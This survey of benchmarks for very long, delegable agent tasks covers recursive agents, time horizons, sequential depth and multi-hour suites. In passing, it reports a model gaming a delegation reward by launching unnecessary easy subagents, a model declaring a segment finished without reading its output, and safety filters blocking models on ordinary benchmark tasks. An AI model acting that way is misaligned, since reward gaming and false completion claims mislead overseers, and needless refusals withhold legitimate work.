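# Benchmarks for very long, parallelisable and mixed agent tasks: how to test decomposition, delegation and coordination

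## Why existing tests of delegating agents were found too narrow

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks and a way to check whether each result passes. Most benchmarks give one agent one job. Agents can now also split a large job, hand the parts to other agents and combine the results, and testing that skill requires a particular kind of task. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (May 2026), Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues trained agents to delegate and tried them on three test beds. They ended the paper by asking for a kind of benchmark that none of the three provided.

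An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly calls tools (such as a web search, a file editor or a Python session) and reads the results until it stops. The software around the model, which supplies the tools and sets the limits, is the *harness*. A benchmark score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and the harness can make a large difference. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in a harness that let agents start further, fully equipped agents. This set-up scored 81.36% on a test of long documents, against 71.75% for a single coding agent with the same model. The lower figure comes from an earlier paper, so other differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

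A model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called its *context window*. Everything the agent reads and writes during a run takes up space in that window. The model's recall starts to get worse long before the window is full, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot".

The running example here is a team that wants to move an eight-module program from an old library to a new one. The first step is to survey the new library's documentation and work out what replaces each old call. Each of the eight modules then has to be ported. The ported modules probably won't work together at first, so the next step is integration debugging. The final step is to check that the whole program still behaves as it did and no longer calls the old library. One agent could do all of this in a single long run. Alternatively,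 one agent, the *orchestrator*, could manage the overall job and start a *subagent* for the survey, eight more for the ports, and others for the later steps, each with its own context window. *Decomposition* is choosing how to divide the job into parts, and *delegation* is choosing whether to hand over a part, to whom and with what instructions.

Gandhi and colleagues give three reasons to delegate. The first is that each subagent starts with a fresh context, so the one that ports the fifth module does not have to carry the history of the other four. It can work through tens of thousands of tokens and, by Anthropic's account, often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. The second is that the pieces are smaller problems, and a model that would fail at the whole migration may manage one module. The third is speed, since eight subagents can port eight modules at the same time. Delegation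 does not always bring all of these advantages. A job can be too long for any context window and still consist of steps that have to wait for one another, in which case delegation relieves the memory limit but saves no time.

### Recursive language models

The closest earlier work, *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), dealt with reading long texts. Its method stores the text as a variable in a Python session, outside the model's context window. The model is given the text's length and a short opening passage, then writes code that cuts the text into slices and calls a language model on each one, in a loop if needed. *Recursion depth* is the number of levels of such calls. At depth one, the called models only answer. At greater depths, they get their own Python sessions and can call further models.

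GPT-5 was tested on a task that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. It scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, and 43.9 when a harness stored the text in a variable but allowed no sub-calls. With sub-calls, it scored 58.0 at recursion depth one and 76.0 at depth three. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the harness before any delegation. Deeper recursion did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, fell from 48.0 at depth one to 26.0 at depth two on Oolong, a test of long-document reading. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to syntax errors, which sub-calls multiply.

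Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced the method with other open models and got a similar result. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 42.1% on Oolong at depth one and 33.7% at depth two. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, its score fell from 100% with no recursion to 70% at depth two, while the average time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. These are single runs of 20 questions each. DeepSeek's unaided Oolong score of zero is also doubtful because, according to Wang's debugging notes, the model found answers but failed to put them in the required format. Still, by early 2026 there was decent reason to doubt that models could use more than one level of delegation without training for it. Zhang and colleagues ran all their calls one after another, so their tests provided no evidence about parallel work.

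### Recursive Agent Optimization

Gandhi and colleagues supplied the training. One model sits at every node of a tree of agents. The root agent receives the task and may start subagents, one at a time or several at once, and those may start more, down to a fixed limit. After a run, every agent in the tree gets a reward of its own:

reward = *s* + λ × (success rate of its immediate children)

Here *s* is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much its children's success counts. With λ at 0.4, an agent that succeeds along with half of its children earns 1.2. The training procedure compares each reward with the average root reward from other runs of the same task. It also gives every level of the tree equal total weight, because the many agents lower down would otherwise outweigh the one at the top.

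The bonus depends on the subagents' success *rate* because, when the researchers rewarded the *number* of successful subagents, the model learned to launch many of them on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its overall success collapsed. The researchers set λ to zero on two of the three test beds, so agents there received no bonus for delegating. The success rate is still an incomplete measure because, as Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, a solved subtask was not necessarily the right one to create.

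The three test beds differ a good deal in shape.

*TextCraft-Synth* is a crafting game based on TextCraft, which Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) built for *ADaPT* using recipes from the video game Minecraft. For example, a beehive needs planks and honeycomb, and the planks need logs. Gandhi and colleagues replaced these recipes with invented ones so that they could make the ingredient trees as deep as they liked. Easy tasks have trees of depth 2 to 3, medium ones 4 to 6, and hard ones 7 to 9. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on medium tasks only.

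*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Oolong-Real* to test long-context reading rather than delegation. The texts are transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, and the questions concern things like dice rolls and spells, which devoted fans had tallied by hand. Each document has at least 55,000 tokens. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on them with a 32,000-token context window, so no agent could read a whole document by itself during training.

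*DeepDive*, by Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), consists of web-research questions. To create each one, a program takes five to nine steps through a network of linked facts, and a language model makes the names and dates along the way vague. The answer is a detail about the last stop. One example starts from a historic state in Southeast Asia and leads to its last ruler, then to a legend about a woman on a mountain, then to a film of the legend, and the answer is the year the film was released. The agent can hardly search for the film before it has identified the legend.

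The table compares an agent trained to work alone with one trained to delegate. Scores are success rates, except on Oolong-Real, where they are average rewards with partial credit. The TextCraft-Synth rows come from the runs with a large context window. Times and tokens cover only tasks that both agents solved or, on Oolong-Real, those where both scored above zero.

| Test bed | Score: alone / delegating | Seconds: alone / delegating | Tokens: alone / delegating |
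|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, easy | 0.97 / 1.00 | 6.6 / 8.8 | 25K / 34K |
| TextCraft-Synth, medium | 0.87 / 0.98 | 38.1 / 20.9 | 775K / 181K |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard | 0.20 / 0.88 | 180.0 / 73.3 | 8,619K / 1,225K |
| Oolong-Real | 0.20 / 0.32 | 12.6 / 175.4 | 15K / 325K |
| DeepDive | 0.24 / 0.40 | 13.3 / 233.0 | 20K / 561K |

The hard crafting tasks give the most striking result, and context alone cannot explain it. When Gandhi and colleagues cut the window to 8,000 tokens, the lone agent solved no hard task and the delegating agent solved 88%. Fresh context could account for that difference, but the lone agent still solved only 20% with a window of 256,000 tokens, which easily holds any of these tasks. With 25 attempts at each hard task, and credit if any one of them succeeded, the lone agent reached 48%. It is unclear how much of the difference arises while the agents work and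 how much arose in training, because the two scores belong to separately trained models. The delegating model had learned from the rewards of all its subagents, a much denser signal than one verdict per run. The DeepDive evaluation also had only 50 questions, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.40 is eight questions.

The speed-up of up to 2.5 times, also on hard crafting tasks, covers only tasks that both agents solved, which is at most a fifth of the hard ones. It also depends on the hardware. The researchers ran one task at a time on a machine with eight graphics processors, each holding a copy of the model, so subagents working in parallel could use all eight while a lone agent could use only one.

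On the other two test beds, the delegating agent was slower than the lone agent, by 14 times on Oolong-Real and 18 times on DeepDive. The lone agent was quick on Oolong-Real because it had stopped reading and relied on keyword searches, which are fast but often wrong. The delegating agent was slow on DeepDive because each search tends to depend on the answer to the one before. It ran only 1.6% of its subagent calls concurrently there, compared with 83.9% in the crafting game.

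### Smaller copies of the parent task

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their subtasks mostly resemble smaller instances of the parent task. The agents' instructions show this. In TextCraft-Synth, the root agent and every subagent each get a list of items to craft and the same tools. In Oolong-Real, a subagent gets a shorter stretch of transcript and something to find in it. The resemblance is looser in DeepDive, where a subagent usually gets a narrower question but the prompt also suggests using subagents to verify facts.

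This likeness helps with training, because a model that delegates easier versions of its own task gets to practise on them. Gandhi and colleagues credit this self-generated curriculum with some of the faster learning. But a test built on such tasks leaves out much of what makes delegation difficult. In the crafting game, each recipe lists its ingredients, which are the subtasks. The game's lookup tool also reports how deep each item's tree goes, and the instructions recommend a budget of eight to ten steps per level. On Oolong-Real, the prompt tells the agent to cut the text into chunks of about 32,000 characters and give them to subagents; nearly all successful runs did this once and went no deeper. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out a decomposition, but much weaker evidence that it could have found one.

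These tests can still be hard. Lyu and colleagues re-ran the method on TextCraft-Synth with an extra level of difficulty and recursion capped at depth three, and it solved 3.4% of the new tasks. But a deeper recipe tree adds more of the same kind of work.

The library migration is different because only some of its subtasks resemble the whole job. A single port looks like a small migration, but the survey produces a list of changes that every port depends on. Integration debugging starts from a failing test whose cause might be in any of the eight modules, and the final check ends in a verdict on other agents' work. Gandhi and colleagues say their experiments lack this kind of variety, and list retrieval, verification, implementation, debugging and synthesis as subtasks that differ in kind from their parent task. They also want evaluations to measure how efficiently an agent uses computation,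 whereas most now measure only whether it succeeded.

They ask for new benchmarks that test "ultra-long horizons, parallelizable task structure, adaptive compute allocation, and multi-agent coordination". The migration involves all four to some degree. It is long, and would be longer with eighty modules. The ports can run in parallel, but only after the survey, and debugging has to wait until they are done, which limits how much time extra agents can save. A module that calls the old library twice needs less computation than one built around it, so an agent that uses the same amount on both will use too much on the first or too little on the second. If two subagents give different new names to a function their modules share, both ports may pass their own tests even though the program no longer runs.

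## Measuring how long a task is: human time, turns, work and sequential depth

Gandhi and colleagues asked for very long tasks, but benchmark builders do not agree on what makes a task long. The library migration might take a programmer two weeks. One model might finish it in 60 turns and another in 400, where a *turn* is one reply from the model, with all the commands it contains. There might be only 30 points at which the agent has to see a result before it can decide what to do next. These are three different measures of length, and the last has the most to do with whether extra agents could finish the job sooner.

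### The time a human expert needs

Human time is the best-known measure, largely because of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

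METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. For most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

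*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, according to METR figures that appear in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

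The horizon is an amount of serial human labour, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended, and agents usually do this work several times faster than people (METR, 2026). Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

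METR deliberately excludes tasks that are long only because they combine many separable pieces, which are the tasks delegation handles best. It wants each task to be a unit that nobody could trivially split, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. By METR's rule, the eight ports in the migration are closer to eight medium tasks than to one long one. The rule suits METR's purposes, but it makes a long time horizon weak evidence that a model can divide up a job.

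The measurements also become less reliable as tasks get longer. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it warned that the suite was unreliable above 16 hours.

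In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In another, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

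In November 2026, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Progress was weaker on work that called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

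### The turns and tokens a model uses

Human baselines are slow to collect, so many papers report how many turns or steps a model takes. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) argues that this count depends as much on the model's habits as on the task. For example, one model checks every command before sending the next, while another writes a single script that does everything.

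Their example is TMax, a large set of tasks generated by a language model, in which an agent types commands into a terminal. Its creators report an average of 16.3 turns. On 88 of the tasks, Google's Gemini took a median of 8 turns when it didn't have to minimise them. Yet Huang and colleagues found that the median task needed only one turn, because a model that knew it had a single turn could write all the commands at once and pass.

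Token counts have the same problem, because Gandhi and colleagues' lone agent used about seven times as many tokens as their delegating agent to solve the same hard crafting tasks.

### Work and sequential depth

Huang and colleagues replace the turn count with two quantities from the theory of parallel computing. *Work* is the number of operations a task needs. *Sequential depth*, or depth, is the number of turns that must happen one after another because the agent needs to read each output before choosing its next commands.

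The definition of depth has to deal with luck. An agent that happens to guess the version of a database can skip the step of looking it up, but the task still called for that step. Huang and colleagues therefore consider every starting state that fits the instructions and that the reference solution could handle with some adaptation. These states differ in details the instructions leave open, such as file contents, software versions and default settings. Depth is the fewest turns that are enough whichever of these states the agent faces:

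*D*\* = min over strategies π of [ max over states *e* of *n*(π, *e*) ]

Here *n*(π, *e*) is the number of turns that strategy π needs when the environment starts in state *e*. The strategy can depend only on what the agent has seen so far.

Work is simpler. It is the length, in lines, of the shortest sequence of commands that completes the task for someone who already knows the starting state:

*W*\* = min over successful command sequences *a* of |*a*|

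A person with that knowledge has nothing to look up and makes no mistakes, so exploration and recovery from errors add to depth but not to work.

Suppose the migration includes renaming a function in 800 files, with a different new name in each. That could take 800 lines, but if the names are known, the agent could write them all in one reply, so the depth is one. Suppose the program then stops with an unfamiliar error, fixing it uncovers another, and this happens ten times. The fixes may total ten short lines, but the agent needs about ten turns to find them.

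An agent can sometimes complete two dependent steps in one turn. If the second step needs a number that the first one produces, a script can pass it along. A script can also branch, with one set of commands for each outcome the agent anticipated. The agent needs a new turn only when it must see a result before it can write the next commands. Depth can therefore be much smaller than the number of steps on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent subtasks.

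Sequential depth is harder to measure when work can be done in parallel. If each of the eight ports held ten surprises, the depth of that stage would in theory be about 10 rather than 80, because one reply could carry the next command for all eight. But the model would have to run eight debugging sessions at once, within a limit on the length of its replies. If a single model worked through the ports one by one, the stage would look eight times deeper than it is.

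### Estimating depth with a cap on turns

Nobody can try every strategy on every possible state, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth by experiment. They cap the number of turns at 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80, tell the agent the cap and advise it to batch its commands. The harness ends the session when the turns run out. A task's estimated depth is the smallest cap under which the agent passes it.

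An open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, first tries each task twice without any of these caps. If it fails both times, the task gets no estimate. Otherwise, it works up from the smallest cap, with at most two tries at each. A second open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then tries the caps below the first model's result, and the task's final estimate is the lower of the two.

The method works only with models that merge their commands when they have few turns. To check this, Huang and colleagues wrote puzzles whose ten steps were either independent or formed a chain that a script could follow. Both models passed all 12 runs with three turns. An older model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed none, because it still went through the steps one or two turns at a time. In a control puzzle, each of six steps was encrypted with the answer to the previous one, and no model could pass it in three turns.

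Huang and colleagues then audited 734 terminal tasks from six existing sets. Language models had generated four of the sets, and people had written or reviewed the other two.

| Task set | Origin | Sampled / solved | Solved tasks that pass within 3 turns | Median depth | Median turns without a cap | Median work (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | synthetic | 100 / 94 | 100% | 1 | 5 | 58 |
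| FACET | synthetic | 210 / 53 | 92% | 2 | 7 | 204 |
| SETA | synthetic | 100 / 91 | 98% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| RST | synthetic | 200 / 58 | 79% | 2 | 7 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | human | 39 / 37 | 89% | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | human | 85 / 68 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 11 |

Automatic generation has mostly made tasks bigger without requiring the agent to stop and read output more often. Of the 296 solved synthetic tasks, 94% pass within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten pass in one turn, before the model has read any output. The human-made sets are only slightly deeper, with 10% of their solved tasks needing a cap of five or more turns, against 6% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic tasks contain more work, with a median of 68 lines against 17 for the human-made ones.

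A task with a depth of one can still be hard. When the models had to do such tasks in a single turn, they wrote about twice as many tokens as they did without a turn cap, because they had to reason about the environment instead of inspecting it. But these tasks are a poor test of delegation, because an orchestrator has little to gain from starting subagents if one reply can hold the whole solution. The same turn cap can also test for shortcuts in tasks that are supposed to be long.

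Eleven of the human-made tasks had a depth of at least five. Agents spent some of their turns on these tasks dealing with surprises, such as old command-line interfaces and truncated files, and others reading long outputs or waiting for slow commands. The number of turns spent reading and waiting depends on the harness, which shows at most 10,000 bytes of output per turn and waits up to 60 seconds before the model has to reply again. A ten-minute build could therefore add about ten turns in which the agent decides nothing. Some of the measured depth comes from these settings, so the same tasks would be shallower in a harness that showed more output per turn or waited longer.

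Depth helps predict which tasks other models fail. For the two human-made sets, Huang and colleagues compared depth with published pass rates using partial rank correlation, which removes the effect of a third quantity. With work held constant, deeper tasks had lower pass rates (−0.31). The number of turns a model took had almost no correlation with pass rate once depth was held constant (+0.06). Only tasks large in both depth and work were clearly harder than the rest.

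The measure may be partly circular. If DeepSeek fails a hard task by bad luck even though the cap was sufficient, the task's estimated depth goes up, which would make depth and difficulty rise together. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on tasks that DeepSeek had passed in both of its uncapped runs, where such bad luck is rare, and the correlation got stronger (−0.43). This answers most of the concern, but the correlation is still moderate and the sets contain only 105 solved tasks in total.

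The gaps in coverage are harder to fix. The models failed 333 of the 734 sampled tasks, including about three-quarters of FACET and 71% of RST, so the depth of those tasks is unknown. Some may be deep, and others may be hard for unrelated reasons. The sampling also left out tasks that need graphics processors, large downloads or long builds. An estimate will be too high if both models merge commands badly, and too low if a model makes a lucky guess about the one starting state it faces. GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate on a quarter of the existing tasks it tried, so a third model might well lower some more.

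### Tasks built around a step that goes wrong

To get deeper tasks, Huang and colleagues had a language-model agent write them while working in real software. The agent worked in 136 environments, mostly from public collections, that had uncommon programs and no internet access. It explores each environment, chooses an overall goal and splits it into three to six segments, usually six. For each segment, it writes the instructions, carries them out, and then writes the reference solution and the checks. Each new segment starts from the state the previous one left.

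Every segment contains a *key step*, where the usual method fails in this environment and the agent can discover this only by running the commands. The instructions state the goal and every file name or address that the checks rely on, but not the fix. The next segment has to use something that exists only after the key step is done.

One task has six segments and concerns a plugin for private network connections. In the third segment, the agent has to make the plugin work with a newer version of the program that loads it. Copying the file into the new version's directory appears to succeed because it produces no error. But the program searches for plugins in a different place, and the agent can find out whether the copy works only by loading it from its full path. Later segments package the corrected files and move the whole installation. The reference solution is 162 lines long, and the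 estimated depth is 40.

The process produced 105 tasks, for about $1.08 each. Huang and colleagues tested the checks by replaying the reference solutions with parts missing. When they removed a key step, the segment failed in 598 of 604 cases and the next segment failed in 421 of 500, so most segments build on the ones before.

DeepSeek solved 54 of the tasks. Their median depth was 40 and their median work was 315 lines, both higher than in any of the audited sets. Delivering a task in six parts forces an agent to take at least six turns, but that explains little of a depth of 40. Huang and colleagues also merged the segments of each of 25 tasks into a single instruction and reported that depth did not fall for 17 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 8 of the 17 passed at the original cap and the model failed the other 9. A comparison with older tasks is more convincing.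 In 35 of the environments, an older task already had a measurable depth, and the new task was deeper in every case.

These tasks still cover only part of what Gandhi and colleagues wanted. The agent receives each segment only after declaring the previous one complete, so an orchestrator could not start two at once. The tasks test whether an agent can keep going through a long chain, but offer little chance to divide up the work.

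### Six models' scores, and how failures compound

Each of six models tried every task twice, with no depth cap and a limit of 150 turns. A run passes only if every segment passes, and it stops at the first failure.

| Model | Runs passed | Average share of segments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 0.64 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 0.50 |
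| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 0.43 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 0.38 |

The order of the top three depends on how one scores refusals. Safety filters blocked Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 12 tasks, and it gave empty replies on 3 more. GPT-6.1 Sol's provider blocked it on 7. Huang and colleagues left these tasks out of the two models' scores. If they had counted those tasks as failures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would score about 40% and GPT-6.1 Sol about 41%, while DeepSeek would stay at 40%.

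GLM-5.3-Flash came last, although it was one of the two models that batched commands well enough for measuring depth. Batching can cause mistakes when software behaves unexpectedly. GPT-6 Luna, for example, once sent five commands in a single turn, and the first stopped to ask for confirmation and consumed the rest as input. The model declared the segment finished without reading the output.

The gap between the best and worst models is much smaller when measured one segment at a time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. If a run has to pass six segments in a row, the rates multiply:

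- 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.88⁶ ≈ 0.46
- 0.74⁶ ≈ 0.16

The observed shares of runs that passed all six were 47% and 16%, and rounding accounts for the one-point difference. A 14-point gap per segment becomes a nearly threefold gap over the whole task. Huang and colleagues connect this to *The illusion of diminishing returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026), which studies how small differences in reliability per step add up over long tasks.

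The close match doesn't show that the failures are independent, because the 88% is a geometric mean of the observed rates for the successive segments, and multiplying it by itself six times has to give roughly the observed total. Predicting the score on a longer task, however, does require an assumption about how the failures are related. For example, an agent that ported each module correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would port all eighty modules of a larger migration correctly in only about 45% of runs.

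*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to time instead of segments. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon should then be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that predicts an 80% horizon of about 18 minutes, and METR's figure was 20. The fit is good, but this is only one model, and METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length.

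The chance of success on a real project can be higher or lower than the simple multiplication predicts. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, a mistake in the second segment ends the run even if the agent would have noticed it in the fourth, so some of the compounding comes from the scoring rule. In the migration, a mistake in one port might show up during integration debugging, when the agent could still repair it.

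Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In the experiments in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, models received all the knowledge and plans they needed and only had to carry out the steps. When models answered without reasoning first, they made more errors per step after earlier steps had gone wrong. When Qwen3, an open model, reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. If the record of past errors in the context causes the decline, a subagent with a fresh context might avoid it, provided the orchestrator's instructions do not pass the errors on.

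## Suites that keep agents working for hours or days

Each run on the terminal tasks that Huang and colleagues generated lasted at most 150 turns. Other suites let an agent work for hours, often on projects that would take a person days or weeks. They measure how well an agent keeps working toward the goal of a long job. They could also test delegation, but only where the job can be divided into parts that several agents could work on at once.

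*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 large software projects. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks, ranging from legal work to chess, and the same group later expanded it to 77 in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's Seed research group, has 134 tasks, including scientific problems, optimisation and office work. In *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents explore small invented worlds to find out their rules. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run a vending machine for a simulated year.

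| Suite | Tasks | Length of a run | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | limit of 2 to 10 hours; 27.2M tokens on average | under 30% of attempts passed (June 2026) |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | limit of 90 minutes; 9.8M tokens on average | 15.2% of tasks on release (July 2026); 28.3% by October |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 | limit of 3 hours; 27.3M tokens on average | 48.1% of tasks (October 2026) |
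| EdgeBench | 134 | at least 12 hours | 51.3 points out of 100 (July 2026) |
| UltraHorizon | 3 environments | about 35,000 to 200,000 tokens | human participants ahead of the models (September 2025) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 | 3,000 to 6,000 messages; 60M to 100M tokens | $15,515 in the bank (September 2026) |

### Software projects and terminal jobs

In one SWE-Marathon project, the agent has to build a working copy of the chat program Slack, with three servers that share their data, a gateway for the older chat protocol IRC, and a web interface. Messages in a channel must be numbered in a single sequence without gaps, even when people post through different servers at the same time. When the grader kills one server, the other two have to keep running. An agent with a browser then tries to use the program as a person would. In one case the servers passed their tests, but new users could not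 get past the registration window.

Three agents could share this job once they agreed on how to store and number the messages. The suite also includes a rewrite of Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. It has 31 controllers and several other large components, which leaves plenty of work to delegate. Other projects are more sequential. To speed up one small program for a custom processor, an agent has to measure each change before choosing the next. Extra agents could try alternatives, but they could hardly divide the work.

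Desai and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to "resistance to atomic subtask decomposition". The components depend on one another, but that does not rule out dividing the work. For the suite's C compiler project, they cite an Anthropic article about building such a compiler with a team of Claude agents working in parallel.

Each project would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every project five times, and none passed more than 30% of the time. Most projects require every test to pass. One agent scored zero after submitting a compiler that passed 778 of the 780 visible tests.

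Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has shorter and more varied jobs. In one, which resembles the running example, the agent has to update a program that uses LangChain, a library for building language-model applications, after a change to the library that breaks the old calls. In another, the agent acts as outside counsel on four legal matters, with about 600 documents and 70 stages. Several agents could read the documents at once, but Li and colleagues call the stages "reactive", which suggests that an agent has to answer one before it sees the next. The grader gives partial credit, and a job counts as solved at 95% of the total. Seven models stopped work on the legal job with about 20 minutes left, having earned 80% to 87% of the credit.

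Most models ran in a harness with a single terminal session, so these are mainly scores for agents working alone. On the original 46 jobs, Li and colleagues found that 79% of unsolved runs hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. A team might have got further in the same time, but it would have had a lot left to do, because the average credit for these runs was only 10% to 35%, depending on the model.

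The second version doubled the time limit and changed the harness, which now makes an agent continue working if it wrongly declares that it has finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the original 46 tasks and 14 of the 47 in the corresponding part of the new suite, which adds one task. Li and colleagues also repaired faulty tasks, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra time alone.

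GPT-6 Astra has the newest top score, 48.1%, compared with 28.3% for Grok 4.5 on the first version. Most of the difference comes from 30 new tasks, in which the agent sees examples of a program's behaviour and has to write a program that reproduces it. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these and 13 of the other 47. Grok 4.5 also solved 13 of the original 46, in half the time.

Extra time helped some models more than others. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all its solutions in the first hour, while 42% of solutions across all models came later. Some of this difference reflects how fast the service responds, so a score at a fixed time limit depends partly on that speed. A step took 23 seconds with MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds with Hunyuan hy4. Under a one-hour limit, Hunyuan hy4 would have dropped from fourth place to ninth.

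### Improvement over twelve hours

ByteDance Seed designed EdgeBench to measure how much an agent improves during a run. Thirteen of the tasks require large proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agent writes part of a proof, runs the checker and repairs what fails. It can also submit its current version to a separate judge for feedback and then extend the proof. Experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours per task across the suite and reaches 320 hours for the longest.

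Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came first, with an average of 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. GPT-5.5 reached 48.4. ByteDance Seed then fitted a curve to each model's average:

*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^β)

Here *S* is the best score so far after *t* hours, *C* is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *m* is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. The curve has the same form as METR's time-horizon curve, except that it rises with time instead of falling. It accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in every model's average.

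Such a close fit is less surprising than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and sudden jumps in individual runs. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. When the curve was fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. But there was not much left to predict, since Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 3 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth. The result is good evidence that average progress slows in a regular way, but it only weakly supports this particular formula.

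ByteDance Seed explains the curve by treating each task as a network of small gains, where each gain makes its neighbours easier to reach. If that is right, an agent often has several promising next steps, which a team could pursue at the same time. But the network is theoretical, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell how many of a real task's steps are independent. ByteDance Seed also found that one continuous run did better than independent restarts, so giving the same task to several agents that never share what they learn is a poor substitute for a long run.

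### Hidden rules and a simulated business

UltraHorizon's runs are much shorter, but the agent has to work out how its world behaves. In the Mystery Grid, it moves around a 10-by-10 board where some squares hold a letter from A to E, each with a hidden effect. Landing on A, for example, adds two points if the total number of steps is divisible by three and subtracts one point otherwise. The effect of E depends on the agent's position. The agent starts with 20 units of energy, uses one on each move and can reset the game up to 20 times. It can keep notes and run Python code. After a required number of steps, typically 50, it gets one chance to submit its explanation of all five letters.

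Luo and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5. To test whether task length caused the low scores, they varied the number of letters and set no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. Its score fell from 34.4% with one letter to 5.62% with five. They conclude that long horizons could be the main bottleneck.

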